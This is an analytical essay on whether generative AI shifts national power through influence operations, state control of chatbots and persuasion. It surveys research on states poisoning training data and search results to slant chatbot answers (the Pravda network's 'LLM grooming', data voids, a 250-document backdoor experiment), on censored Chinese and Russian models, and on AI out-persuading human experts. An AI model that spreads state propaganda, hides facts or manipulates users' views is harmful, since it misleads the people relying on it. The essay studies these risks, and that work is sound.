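Chinese military writing is often cited as proof of a larger ambition. Since the late 2010s, its main term for online influence has been "cognitive domain operations", which combine psychological warfare with cyber operations to shape how an adversary thinks and decides. *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2024), testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, analyses this literature. Some Chinese researchers treat the mind as the new focus of warfare. They reason that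 a war ends when the enemy decides to give up, and that it may be possible to bring about that decision with little physical destruction.

This is not yet official doctrine. A strategy textbook that China's National Defense University published in 2020 has a different list of new domains, including space, the deep sea and the polar regions. Much of the writing on generative AI is also about defence, because its authors fear that the United States will use the technology to undermine the Communist Party. But some are openly interested in attack. A 2022 article called for bots to flood an enemy's social networks, and researchers at a state defence company predicted in 2023 that accounts based on ChatGPT would be more influential and better hidden than those run by people. The literature is somewhat smaller than it looks, because at least two of the articles were soon republished elsewhere by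 their authors.

In early 2024, Beauchamp-Mustafaga had found no direct evidence that the Chinese military was using generative AI for influence operations. He believed the military could do so if it chose to, and that even the original ChatGPT would be good enough for its basic needs. One political obstacle was that a language model may produce text the Communist Party forbids, and the official who deployed it may have to answer for that.

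Military purchasing gives firmer evidence of intent than essays do. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests to suppliers from 2023 and 2024. One was for a system that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and help make fakes from them. Another was for a simulation of how information spreads through online networks and how public opinion changes in response. But most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The requests also don't show whether anyone delivered a working system.

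Beauchamp-Mustafaga quotes a 2023 review in which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute judged that Chinese operations were becoming more effective, but he also cites evidence that China's efforts around Taiwan's 2020 election achieved very little. Beijing keeps paying for such work, but he suggests that officials may just be trying to please Xi Jinping, so the spending is poor evidence of success.

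### From cheaper messages to political effect

The case for cheap influence is strong on production, because a state can now get more convincing messages for the same money. But this increases its political effect only if writing was the main thing holding it back. If an operation spends a tenth of its budget on writing, free text saves it only that tenth. If its main difficulty is getting noticed, the saving may achieve almost nothing.

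The accounts must also last long enough to build an audience. Platforms look for groups of accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. Varied, human-sounding text removes some signs of coordination, but others remain because thousands of accounts serving one purpose have to coordinate somehow. Schroeder and colleagues don't expect detection to stop every swarm, but they think it could make running one more expensive again. Lawfare reports that detection has become harder partly because platforms chose to cut the teams responsible for it.

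Rivals will have the same tools. Olejnik expects everyone involved in elections and referendums to use them soon, with roughly equal access unless governments restrict it. A state then gains an advantage only if cheap text helps that state more than its rivals. China's military has complained of lacking skilled linguists, so it might benefit more than a country that has plenty. China also blocks most large foreign platforms, so it can reach Americans online more easily than Americans can reach Chinese citizens.

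Some of the proposed effects are hard to test. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure, because news that fake accounts are everywhere makes people distrust real ones. That may be true, but if an operation counts as successful whether it stays secret or is exposed, almost no result could show that it failed.

The link between cost and effect is most direct for harassment. A campaign to silence a legislator has to reach only one person and doesn't have to persuade anyone, whereas a campaign to change an election has to persuade part of a large public. Abuse that once required a large paid staff now requires very few people. If the legislator stops speaking about Taiwan, the foreign government behind the campaign has gained something even if public opinion hasn't changed.

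## The view that effects on national power will stay small

Many researchers who study elections and the media accept that AI makes persuasion cheaper, and some accept that it also makes it more effective, but they still expect it to have little effect on the balance of power between states. They argue that people notice only a tiny part of what is published and give less weight to sources they don't know. On the questions people care about most, party loyalty usually decides their views, and they hear the other side's arguments as well. They add that even if public opinion in a country changes, its government still has the same army, trading partners and neighbours.

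A message has to get past all of these obstacles, so the losses multiply. If a tenth of a population notices a campaign, a tenth of those people change their minds, and a tenth of those changes last until a decision is due, the campaign has moved one person in a thousand. A persuader twice as skilful would move two in a thousand.

The claim about unfamiliar sources looks like the weakest part of the argument. In the 2026 experiment on AI models' perceived national origin, a rival country's model persuaded people just as well as any other. But the participants had already agreed to take part, and distrust may matter most earlier, when people decide whom to listen to.

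### The demand for misinformation

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) develops the argument about scarce attention in response to predictions that generative AI would flood the public with false stories. It argues that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, and that supply has little effect. False stories are already plentiful, free and easy to find, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. A small group of very active users accounts for most of the reading. These users have no special access to false stories, but tend to distrust institutions or be strong partisans. Conspiracy theories are also available to anyone online, but are more popular in more corrupt countries. A million extra false articles would therefore go mostly unread, unless many people wanted such articles and couldn't find any.

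Simon and his co-authors also doubt that better fakes would change much. Forgers have had Photoshop for decades, and fact-checkers still struggle more with real pictures taken out of context than with deepfakes. AI can also help journalists, and because people see far more reliable content than misleading content, a small improvement in reliable content outweighs a large improvement in misleading content. They estimate that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than it raised the appeal of reliable news for the harm to outweigh the benefit. Personalised messages still have to reach their targets, and the cost of reaching people was already the main constraint.

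This argument is older than today's models, and some of its premises have held up better than others. People's attention is as limited as it was in 2023. The doubts about personalisation have also held up, but not for the reason Simon and his co-authors gave. They thought that models knew too little about their users to tailor a message well, but researchers have since given models that information, and it helped very little. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (Argyle, 2025) describes one set of experiments in which the information made no detectable difference.

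But the three authors also set aside chatbots that form relationships with people, calling the idea "entirely speculative". People now seek out chatbots themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain the news isn't looking for propaganda, but may get some anyway if the model slants its answer. In that case, the propaganda's reach depends on demand for help, which is high, rather than on demand for propaganda.

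The argument also covers only misinformation. A government that wants a foreign public to oppose a tariff can use carefully selected facts, and the ratio of 20 to 100 doesn't apply to those. Most of the evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media, and Simon and his co-authors say they can't rule out larger effects elsewhere. Many of the countries where large powers compete for influence are poorer and have weaker media.

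### Forty-nine field experiments

The best evidence that persuasion fails in practice comes from American elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 existing experiments on mail, phone calls, doorstep visits, television and online advertising. Most were randomised trials run with real campaigns. The paper pooled their results in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to the more precise studies. When campaigns contacted voters within two months of a general election, the average effect was about zero. The best estimate was that contact persuaded one voter in 800, and the most optimistic estimate consistent with the data was one in 175.

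Only a few small studies had looked at personal conversations, so Kalla and Broockman ran nine studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers from door to door. In the experiments, voters first took an online survey with dozens of questions on many subjects, which made it harder for them to connect it with the later visit. Canvassers then visited and gave each person who came to the door either a pitch for a candidate or a placebo message. Only these people received the follow-up surveys, so everyone in the comparison had spoken with a canvasser.

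This design removes the problem of scarce attention, and persuasion still mostly failed. Across all the old and new studies of personal contact close to a general election, the average effect was 0.58 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66. The canvassers were competent, since the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor.

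Timing made a large difference. In three general-election races, Kalla and Broockman could compare early contact with late contact (effects in percentage points):

| Race and method | Early contact, measured soon after | Same early contact, measured later | Contact close to election day |
|---|---|---|---|
| State legislature, mail | +3.0 | −0.7 | +1.6 |
| Governor, television | +5.4 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
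| Ohio Senate 2016, doorstep | +5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

Only the effects in the first column differ reliably from zero. A researcher who had looked only at those effects would have concluded that campaigns work well. Most experiments on AI persuasion have a similar limitation, because they measure attitudes straight after the conversation.

Kalla and Broockman found no effect from advertising in their experiments. They think that by election day voters have already heard both sides' arguments and kept the ones they care about, so one more message adds nothing. Their results support a different version of the common sceptical claim that rival messages cancel out. If each side's advertising worked and the other side's replies undid it, the experiments would still have detected the effect, because opponents don't know which voters are in the treatment group and can't aim their replies at them.

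There were exceptions. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who supported abortion rights, then wrote to tell them that their Republican senator did not consistently do so. Many hadn't known, and some changed their vote. Working America used its early experiments to find which voters were responding, then sent its canvassers to them. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than its usual targeting, according to *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017). Few campaigns can afford such experiments. AI could make the conversations much cheaper, but somebody would still have to survey the voters, and most don't respond.

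The experiments mostly measured a single contact, so small effects could still add up over a whole campaign. There was little evidence on television and online advertising. Campaigns can also change who votes and what the media discuss, which the meta-analysis did not examine.

### Why some attitudes move more easily than others

Even if the average persuasive effect in general elections is near zero, Kalla and Broockman found clear effects in primaries and ballot measure campaigns. Most of those contests in their data were competitive, so competition alone can't explain why persuasion fails in general elections. The party label probably accounts for much of the difference. Voters in a general election see a party label for every candidate and weeks of coverage, whereas all the candidates in a primary belong to the same party and a ballot measure usually has no party label.

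Argyle makes a similar distinction. Party loyalty, vote choice, prejudice against other groups and opinions on prominent moral questions tend to resist change, while opinions on less prominent policies are easier to change. The experiments with AI fit this pattern. Conversations with leading models moved attitudes on a policy issue by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, but the effects on attitudes towards candidates were several points smaller and less consistent. They were smallest in the United States, where party divisions are deepest. A model arguing for a national candidate swayed only people who had initially opposed that candidate.

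Opinions on much of foreign policy are probably easier to change. Few voters have firm views about a port lease or a fisheries treaty, and the parties often haven't told them what to think. Neither Argyle nor Kalla and Broockman tested foreign policy opinions, so this is an inference, though a reasonable one. It suggests that a foreign government has more room to shift opinion than the findings on American elections imply.

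Opinions are often easy to change because the people who hold them don't care much about the subject, and politicians have little to fear from voters who don't care. If a port lease, for example, becomes a national dispute, the parties will take sides and newspapers will cover it daily. Voters will then care about the lease, but their opinions will also be much harder to change. A foreign government would have the most influence on questions that a legislature settles quietly and on which public opinion is mild.

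### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, make a broader sceptical argument based on the history of technology. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Such technologies take decades to transform societies because people and organisations have to learn to use them. Electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. The large gains came when factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines.

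In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think humans are already close to the limit at this task. They object that participants in persuasion experiments usually have very little at stake. In one well-known set of tests, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could lose no more than a £20 bonus, which went to charity.

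A government may be hard to persuade to give up territory or a profitable export because it has a lot to lose. But states also want many things from each other that don't require anyone to act against their interests. A minister choosing between a Chinese and a European supplier for a phone network may not know which is better for the country. An adviser could influence that decision without having to overcome any self-interest.

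*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, calls the prediction baseless and says events are already proving it wrong. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-to-one debates. It also cites suicides that people have linked to long conversations with chatbots. The participants had nothing at stake in the debates, so the experiment doesn't test the prediction. The deaths are far more serious, but individual cases can't show how often this happens or whether a human could have had the same influence.

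The more recent experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. AI was clearly more persuasive than human experts, and training the experts "does not appear to close that gap", according to the researchers' summary, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026). This could not have happened if trained humans were close to the limit of persuasion in general, though they may still be close to it when the listener has something to lose.

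Narayanan and Kapoor list democratic backsliding and pollution of the information ecosystem among the serious risks of AI, and they expect AI to help platforms spot coordinated influence operations. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which matters here because armed forces run some of these operations.

Kapoor and Narayanan later restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which announced a new research organisation called STABL. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects on society. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

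That example isn't about foreign policy, but the same reasoning applies. An AI system could draft a trade agreement in an afternoon, and parliaments would still take months or years to ratify it. A foreign ministry would also have to learn when to trust the system's advice. Kapoor and his co-authors want to study such bottlenecks and, where possible, ease them, so sceptics can't assume they will stay as they are. A government that reorganised its foreign service around AI sooner than its rivals might gain an advantage even if everyone had the same models. Kapoor and his co-authors also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make an advantage from earlier reorganisation more likely than one from exclusive technology.

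### Conversations, close contests and material power

A conversation can answer objections in a way an advertisement cannot, as critics of the sceptics often point out, but Working America's canvassers were having conversations too. Unlike a canvasser with a script, a chatbot can bring up dozens of relevant facts and keep talking for as long as the voter likes. The 49 studies do not show what effect this would have. The AI experiments also mostly concern policy issues, so the two bodies of evidence differ in both the persuader and the kind of attitude. Either difference could explain why the AI experiments found large effects and the 49 studies found almost none.

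Small effects can also decide close elections. If a campaign reached every voter and persuaded one in 175 to switch sides, it would change the margin between two candidates by a little over one percentage point, which is more than the margin in some national elections and referendums. But reaching so many voters is expensive, and a foreign government would have to guess in advance which contests will be close. It would also need the winner to do what it wanted once in office. Even then, one win for a friendly party may help the foreign government for only a few years, which is too short for a strategic advantage.

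The last step in the sceptics' argument is that state power rests mostly on things other than political influence. This is true of the size of economies and armies, since better persuasion would not give a small country a large navy. But material power often depends on political consent. In 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected a treaty that would have kept the American naval base at Subic Bay open, and the United States left the following year, although it was by far the stronger country. A rival that could bring about a few such votes would gain an advantage that would otherwise require a very expensive military build-up.

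### Which sceptical claims can be tested

Researchers could test the claim about elections by repeating Kalla and Broockman's design with AI in place of the canvassers. They would need a contested general election, a placebo conversation and a survey close to election day. An effect of five points in that survey would be strong evidence against the sceptics, while another result near zero would suggest that the large effects in recent experiments depend on the subject and the timing. A similar experiment on a little-known foreign policy question would show whether opinions on such questions are easier to change, especially if the researchers followed up after the question had become controversial.

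If the demand-side argument is right, the amount of misleading content that people read should stay roughly flat while the amount online grows. Platforms hold the data needed to check this.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about self-interest is harder to settle. Researchers can't ethically persuade people to do themselves serious harm, so they would have to use modest sums of money, and a sceptic could reply that the stakes were too low. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they haven't decided how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. If an AI system won only because it never tired of arguing, that might not count against their prediction, even though the reason would matter little to a government targeted by such a system.

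## The view that power lies in controlling the AI systems people consult

The sceptics' argument about scarce attention applies less to AI assistants, because people choose to consult them. More than a billion people use AI, and a state that could shape the answers they get would not need to run influence campaigns.

For decades, much of the world has relied on search engines such as Google for information. *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, expects that AI companies could take over that role. A search engine lists pages that the user can compare, whereas a chatbot usually gives one answer in its own words, which makes it harder to see whose account it is. A campaign also has to pay for new contacts when its earlier effects fade, but an assistant's users would renew the effect themselves by coming back.

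Matt Freear adds in RUSI's *It's the Algorithm, Stupid* (2025) that people reveal their attitudes as they chat, often without realising it. If a foreign company stores the conversations, a hostile government might learn what a population thinks as well as influence it.

### How a state could shape the answers

The developer has the most direct control because it selects the training text, rewards some answers over others in post-training and writes the model's standing instructions. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Elon Musk's company xAI acknowledged that a software change had steered its chatbot Grok towards a particular political topic.

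A government can pressure AI developers through the law, as China does, and may then gain influence abroad if foreigners adopt those developers' models. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 derivatives of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

A state can also influence models it doesn't control by publishing material intended to reach them. A model may learn from it in training, or a chatbot with a search tool may retrieve it when answering a question. Companies already sell a similar service, called generative engine optimisation, to brands that want chatbots to mention them. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) quotes the researcher Carl Miller, who thinks states could easily use the same techniques, though he does not accuse these companies of working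 for states.

### Experiments with slanted chatbots

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. The researchers randomly gave each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without saying it might be slanted. In one task, participants rated their opinions on two obscure subjects, asked the chatbot about them and rated their opinions again. Most used the chatbot like a search engine. About four in five began by asking what the subject was, and only about 6 percent asked for the chatbot's opinion.

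The slant still affected them. Compared with the neutral group, Democrats who talked with the conservative chatbot moved towards the conservative position on subjects that conservatives usually support, and Republicans who talked with the liberal one moved away from it. On subjects that liberals usually support, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, which had moved both parties in a liberal direction.

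In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then submitted a final version. On average, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot raised education's share by an average of 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. All four changes differed reliably from those in the neutral group.

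Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between the persuasive techniques of the slanted and neutral chatbots, but the chatbots emphasised different things. The conservative one, for example, talked more about security and defence. Shifting emphasis in this way is close to what a state would want, because it changes decisions without an obvious argument. But the budget was imaginary, the conversations averaged only five exchanges, and the researchers measured the effects only immediately afterwards.

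*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 336 participants rated how much they wanted to spend on American defence on a scale from 1 to 8, discussed it with one of three chatbots and rated it again. The chatbots drew on the same facts, but one favoured an increase, one favoured a cut and one was neutral. Support for spending rose by 0.18 points with the chatbot that favoured an increase, fell by 0.44 with the one that favoured a cut and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one. Only the chatbot that favoured an increase had an effect reliably different from the neutral one's.

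Wise and colleagues instructed both slanted chatbots to persuade as well as to frame the issue around people's values, so their experiment can't support their conclusion that framing alone is enough to manipulate people. They also report a backfire effect, in which people moved away from a chatbot whose values clashed with their own. About 34 percent of conservatives raised their preferred spending after talking with the chatbot that favoured a cut, but so did 26 percent of those who talked with the neutral one, and there were only 35 people in each group. Another 178 people dropped out or did not complete enough of the study to be counted. If some of them left because they disliked what the chatbot told them, the results would overstate its influence.

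Neither experiment followed people who used a slanted source for months. The closest evidence is an estimate by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, whom Fisher and colleagues cite, that the introduction of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3 to 8 percent of its viewers to vote Republican. Fox viewers chose their source and returned to it, as users of an assistant do. But Fox was a domestic channel with recognisable politics, and a foreign assistant that took sides as openly might lose its users.

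### State media in the training data

Waight and colleagues show how a government can influence chatbots it does not own or regulate. They compared Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of training text, with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with that news, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning certain political leaders and institutions, as many as 24 percent matched. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copied text.

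Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so Waight and colleagues tested what the developers' models had memorized. They gave each model the first half of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media, and the models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of them. This suggests the models were trained on the phrases.

The researchers then trained an open-weight model, Llama 2, on additional Chinese text. After it was trained on 6,400 articles scripted by the state, almost 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects in the same direction.

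Commercial models behaved as one would expect if they had learned from similar material. Nine annotators compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions, after translation into one language, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government in 75 percent of pairs. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. Across 37 countries whose main language few people speak elsewhere, models gave relatively more favourable answers in the local language where the media were less free. Waight and colleagues replicated three of their six studies, including this one, with newer models.

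The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and people under strict governments may write favourably about them for other reasons. Nobody outside the companies can test this by training a commercial model with and without state media. But the experiment with Llama 2 does show that training on state media can have this effect.

The effect is strongest in the state's own language, which limits its value abroad. Answers in Chinese reach China's citizens and Chinese speakers elsewhere, but few voters in France or Brazil. Russian is more useful for foreign influence because many people in Russia's neighbouring countries speak it. Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been unintentional, a by-product of propaganda written for human readers.

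Chatbots also cite state media when they search the web. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined 16 countries and found that, when users asked in the national language, AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of web traffic. State outlets received about as many citations as their traffic would predict, while commercial outlets received only 61 percent of the number theirs would predict, so the gap may not reflect a preference for state media. One possible reason is that commercial publishers often charge for their articles, whereas state outlets often leave theirs free.

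A chatbot could be useful to a state without saying anything false, if it adopted the emphasis of that state's media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, gives the example of the war in Ukraine, where Russian outlets emphasise who controls territory and Ukrainian outlets emphasise whose it legally is.

### The Pravda network and why the audits disagree

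The pro-Kremlin Pravda network seems to be built for machines rather than human readers. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, report that it published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the researchers who named this tactic "LLM grooming" describe influencing chatbots only as the network's potential intent.

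Sadeghi and Blachez's audit for NewsGuard produced the 33 percent figure that Slunkin cites. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports a test of four chatbots in April 2025, in which only 5 percent of 416 answers supported a false claim. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, found Russian state-linked sources in 18 percent of 300 answers, but only two links to the Pravda network. In July 2026, Nilsson-Julien reported on an audit by the British think tank Demos, which tested claims from a fake human rights organisation that the European Union has sanctioned. These audits used different questions and counted different things:

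| Audit | Basis of the questions | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | Repeating a false claim | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13 prompts, from obscure claims to famous ones | Supporting a false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 15 neutral or loaded questions about the war, in five languages | Citing a Russian state-linked source | 18% |
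| Demos, reported by Nilsson-Julien | 50 claims from one sanctioned organisation | Endorsing its claims or treating them as legitimate | 16.6% |

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, and for lumping together answers that repeated a false claim and answers that flagged it as disinformation. All 34 answers that cited a Pravda site were responses to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. The paper attributes this to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search turns up mostly propaganda. Maristany de las Casas found that the wording of questions also mattered. State-linked sources appeared in 11 percent of answers to neutral questions, but in 24 percent when the user demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

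An article in Riddle argues that the findings of NewsGuard and its critics are compatible, because propaganda is most effective on obscure subjects until someone rebuts it. Normally, few users would ask about such subjects. But a propagandist can create a data void by inventing a story that nobody has yet denied, then draw attention to it so that people ask about it.

The audits also don't always test what the public uses. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that Demos had used a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral said its raw models differ from its finished assistant.

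Most of this evidence concerns retrieval, where a developer can block a site. Removing material a model has already learned is much harder. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 of the network's English-language articles in the November 2024 version of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab concludes that this will almost certainly skew future models, but 40,000 pages is only about 0.002 percent of one monthly crawl.

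DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. The documents made models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is very different from changing a model's account of a war.

DFRLab's own tests had mixed results. An open-weight model reproduced a Russian article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. It reproduced nothing from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. The crawler saved mostly empty pages from a set of Chinese propaganda sites because it couldn't read the way the operators had built them. Developers can also filter propaganda out of their data, as the makers of the European model *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) did with the Pravda network.

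### What Chinese models leave out

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, asking each question 100 times. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent and Ernie Bot 32 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent of the time. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

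Weaker technology or censored training data might explain some of this. But weaker technology can't easily explain why the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. If training data were the main cause, asking in English should have removed most of the gap, and it didn't. The fourth Chinese model, ChatGLM, came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and it refused only 10 percent of the time. Pan and Xu say their study can't establish cause, but deliberate restriction is the most likely explanation.

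The restrictions don't always carry over into other languages. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the Chinese model agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English. It was close to uncensored in Spanish and Arabic. NIST is an American government agency with little reason to flatter a Chinese model, so this is fairly good evidence that Kimi K2 Thinking is a poor propaganda tool abroad. DeepSeek did worse in an earlier evaluation by the same body, in which its models echoed inaccurate party narratives four times as often as American ones, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

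### Control at home

China's rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the country's image. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release, and 238 services completed the required filing in 2024. China has also blocked ChatGPT since February 2023, so citizens can't easily switch to a foreign alternative.

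In addition to censoring AI, the regulator uses it to censor other content. After a campaign in 2025, it reported that several companies had improved the models they use to detect and block politically sensitive content. Chatbots can also guide opinion while appearing helpful. When Pan and Xu asked one Chinese model about internet censorship, it left out the system that blocks foreign websites and described the government as lawfully keeping the internet clean.

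Russia is moving in the same direction. *Sovereign Intelligence*, published by the Ukraine Crisis Media Center, an advocacy group that opposes the Kremlin, describes rules that require "sovereign" models to keep their data in Russia and repeat only acceptable narratives. According to the European Leadership Network's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Alice, a chatbot made by the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86 percent of its answers in Russian and refused to answer 86 percent of the same questions in English. Euronews (2026) reports that the audit used only seven questions, so each figure represents six questions. In one case, Alice wrote a truthful answer about the massacre of civilians in Bucha, then replaced it with a refusal before the user could see it.

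It is less clear whether such control makes a government more stable. These audits measured what chatbots wrote but not how it affected the beliefs of Chinese or Russian users, who already live with censored news. The main benefit to the government may be defensive, since an uncensored assistant would give citizens an easy way around existing controls.

### Whether autocrats would mislead themselves

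The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in the 2022 *Foreign Affairs* essay *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could leave autocrats worse informed about their own societies. Democratic governments learn from elections, protests and a free press when their policies are failing, though polarisation can distort those signals. Autocrats suppress most of them. People then hide what they think, and officials report what their superiors want to hear.

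Software that predicts unrest or measures loyalty does not reliably fill this gap, because it is trained on records that fear and censorship have already distorted. If the government acts on the software's predictions, for instance by policing the districts marked as disloyal, it will collect more data that seem to confirm them. The ruler may trust the results because they come from a machine, and few people are free to point out the error.

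The essay appeared shortly before ChatGPT and focused more on prediction than on chatbots. Findings by Waight and colleagues suggest that the problem affects both. A Chinese official who asked a language model about the public mood might get the government's own scripts back.

A government could avoid part of this problem by giving officials uncensored models and commissioning confidential surveys, but these wouldn't reveal opinions that people are too frightened to express to anyone. Rivals wouldn't necessarily benefit from an autocrat's mistakes, since a leader who overestimates public support for a war is more likely to start one.

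### Switching, detection and foreign control

An individual can switch chatbots quickly, so a supplier that slants its answers risks losing users to competitors. Switching is harder for a ministry or bank that has built its software around one model. Many users may also stay because they never notice the slant. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, only 54 percent of people given a slanted chatbot recognised its bias. Those who did were influenced about as much as those who didn't, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

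But a user who spots propaganda can switch to a competing system, which participants in an experiment can't do. Researchers can also expose a slant by putting the same question to several models in several languages, as the audits did. A state therefore faces a trade-off, because a stronger slant changes more minds but is easier to detect.

Even if users stay, the supplier's home government may not control the answers. *Do language models favor their home countries?* compared how four models rated world leaders. The Chinese model DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, but it consistently rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi. Mistral's French model did not especially favour Macron. Grok was very positive about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, despite Musk's stated views at the time. More strikingly, the American models studied by Waight and colleagues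 gave answers in Chinese that favoured the government of China, the United States' main rival.

Exporting an open-weight model gives a government even less control, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model derived from it said such evidence existed. Luong's 100,000 Qwen derivatives are therefore weak evidence of Chinese political influence. Beijing would have much more control over an assistant that a Chinese company ran on its own servers, because the company could change the answers overnight and users could not retrain the model.

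## How persuasive AI systems are and how fast this is rising

All four views depend partly on how persuasive AI systems are, which researchers can measure. In recent experiments, leading models have been more persuasive than skilled humans in written conversation, and the results give a fairly good idea of why. The reason matters for national power because governments also persuade through speeches, short posts and private meetings, where AI may not have the same advantage.

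### AI against human experts

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the hardest test of AI persuasion, four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person discussed one of ten British policy stances in a chat window with either an AI system or a human, without being told which. Each conversation lasted up to ten rounds. Nobody could copy and paste, so the human persuaders couldn't paste in text from a chatbot.

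The human persuaders included ordinary people recruited online, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, and debaters who had competed at world championships. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real participants and competed for bonuses of £1,000. They still lost, as did every other group:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|
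| Ordinary people | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

In the first two experiments, AI systems moved attitudes by an average of 13.9 points compared with the control group. By subtraction, ordinary people moved them by roughly 6 points and elite debaters by roughly 8. AI's lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' lead over people with no special skill, and no individual human was more persuasive than the AI systems. Exceptional persuaders did not stand far above everyone else in this format, although Scott Alexander's argument from the bell curve implies that they would. This suggests that a typed conversation between strangers leaves little room for charisma.

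For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back and used a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point they chose in those conversations. This cut the AI's lead by about a third, from 6.0 points to 4.1.

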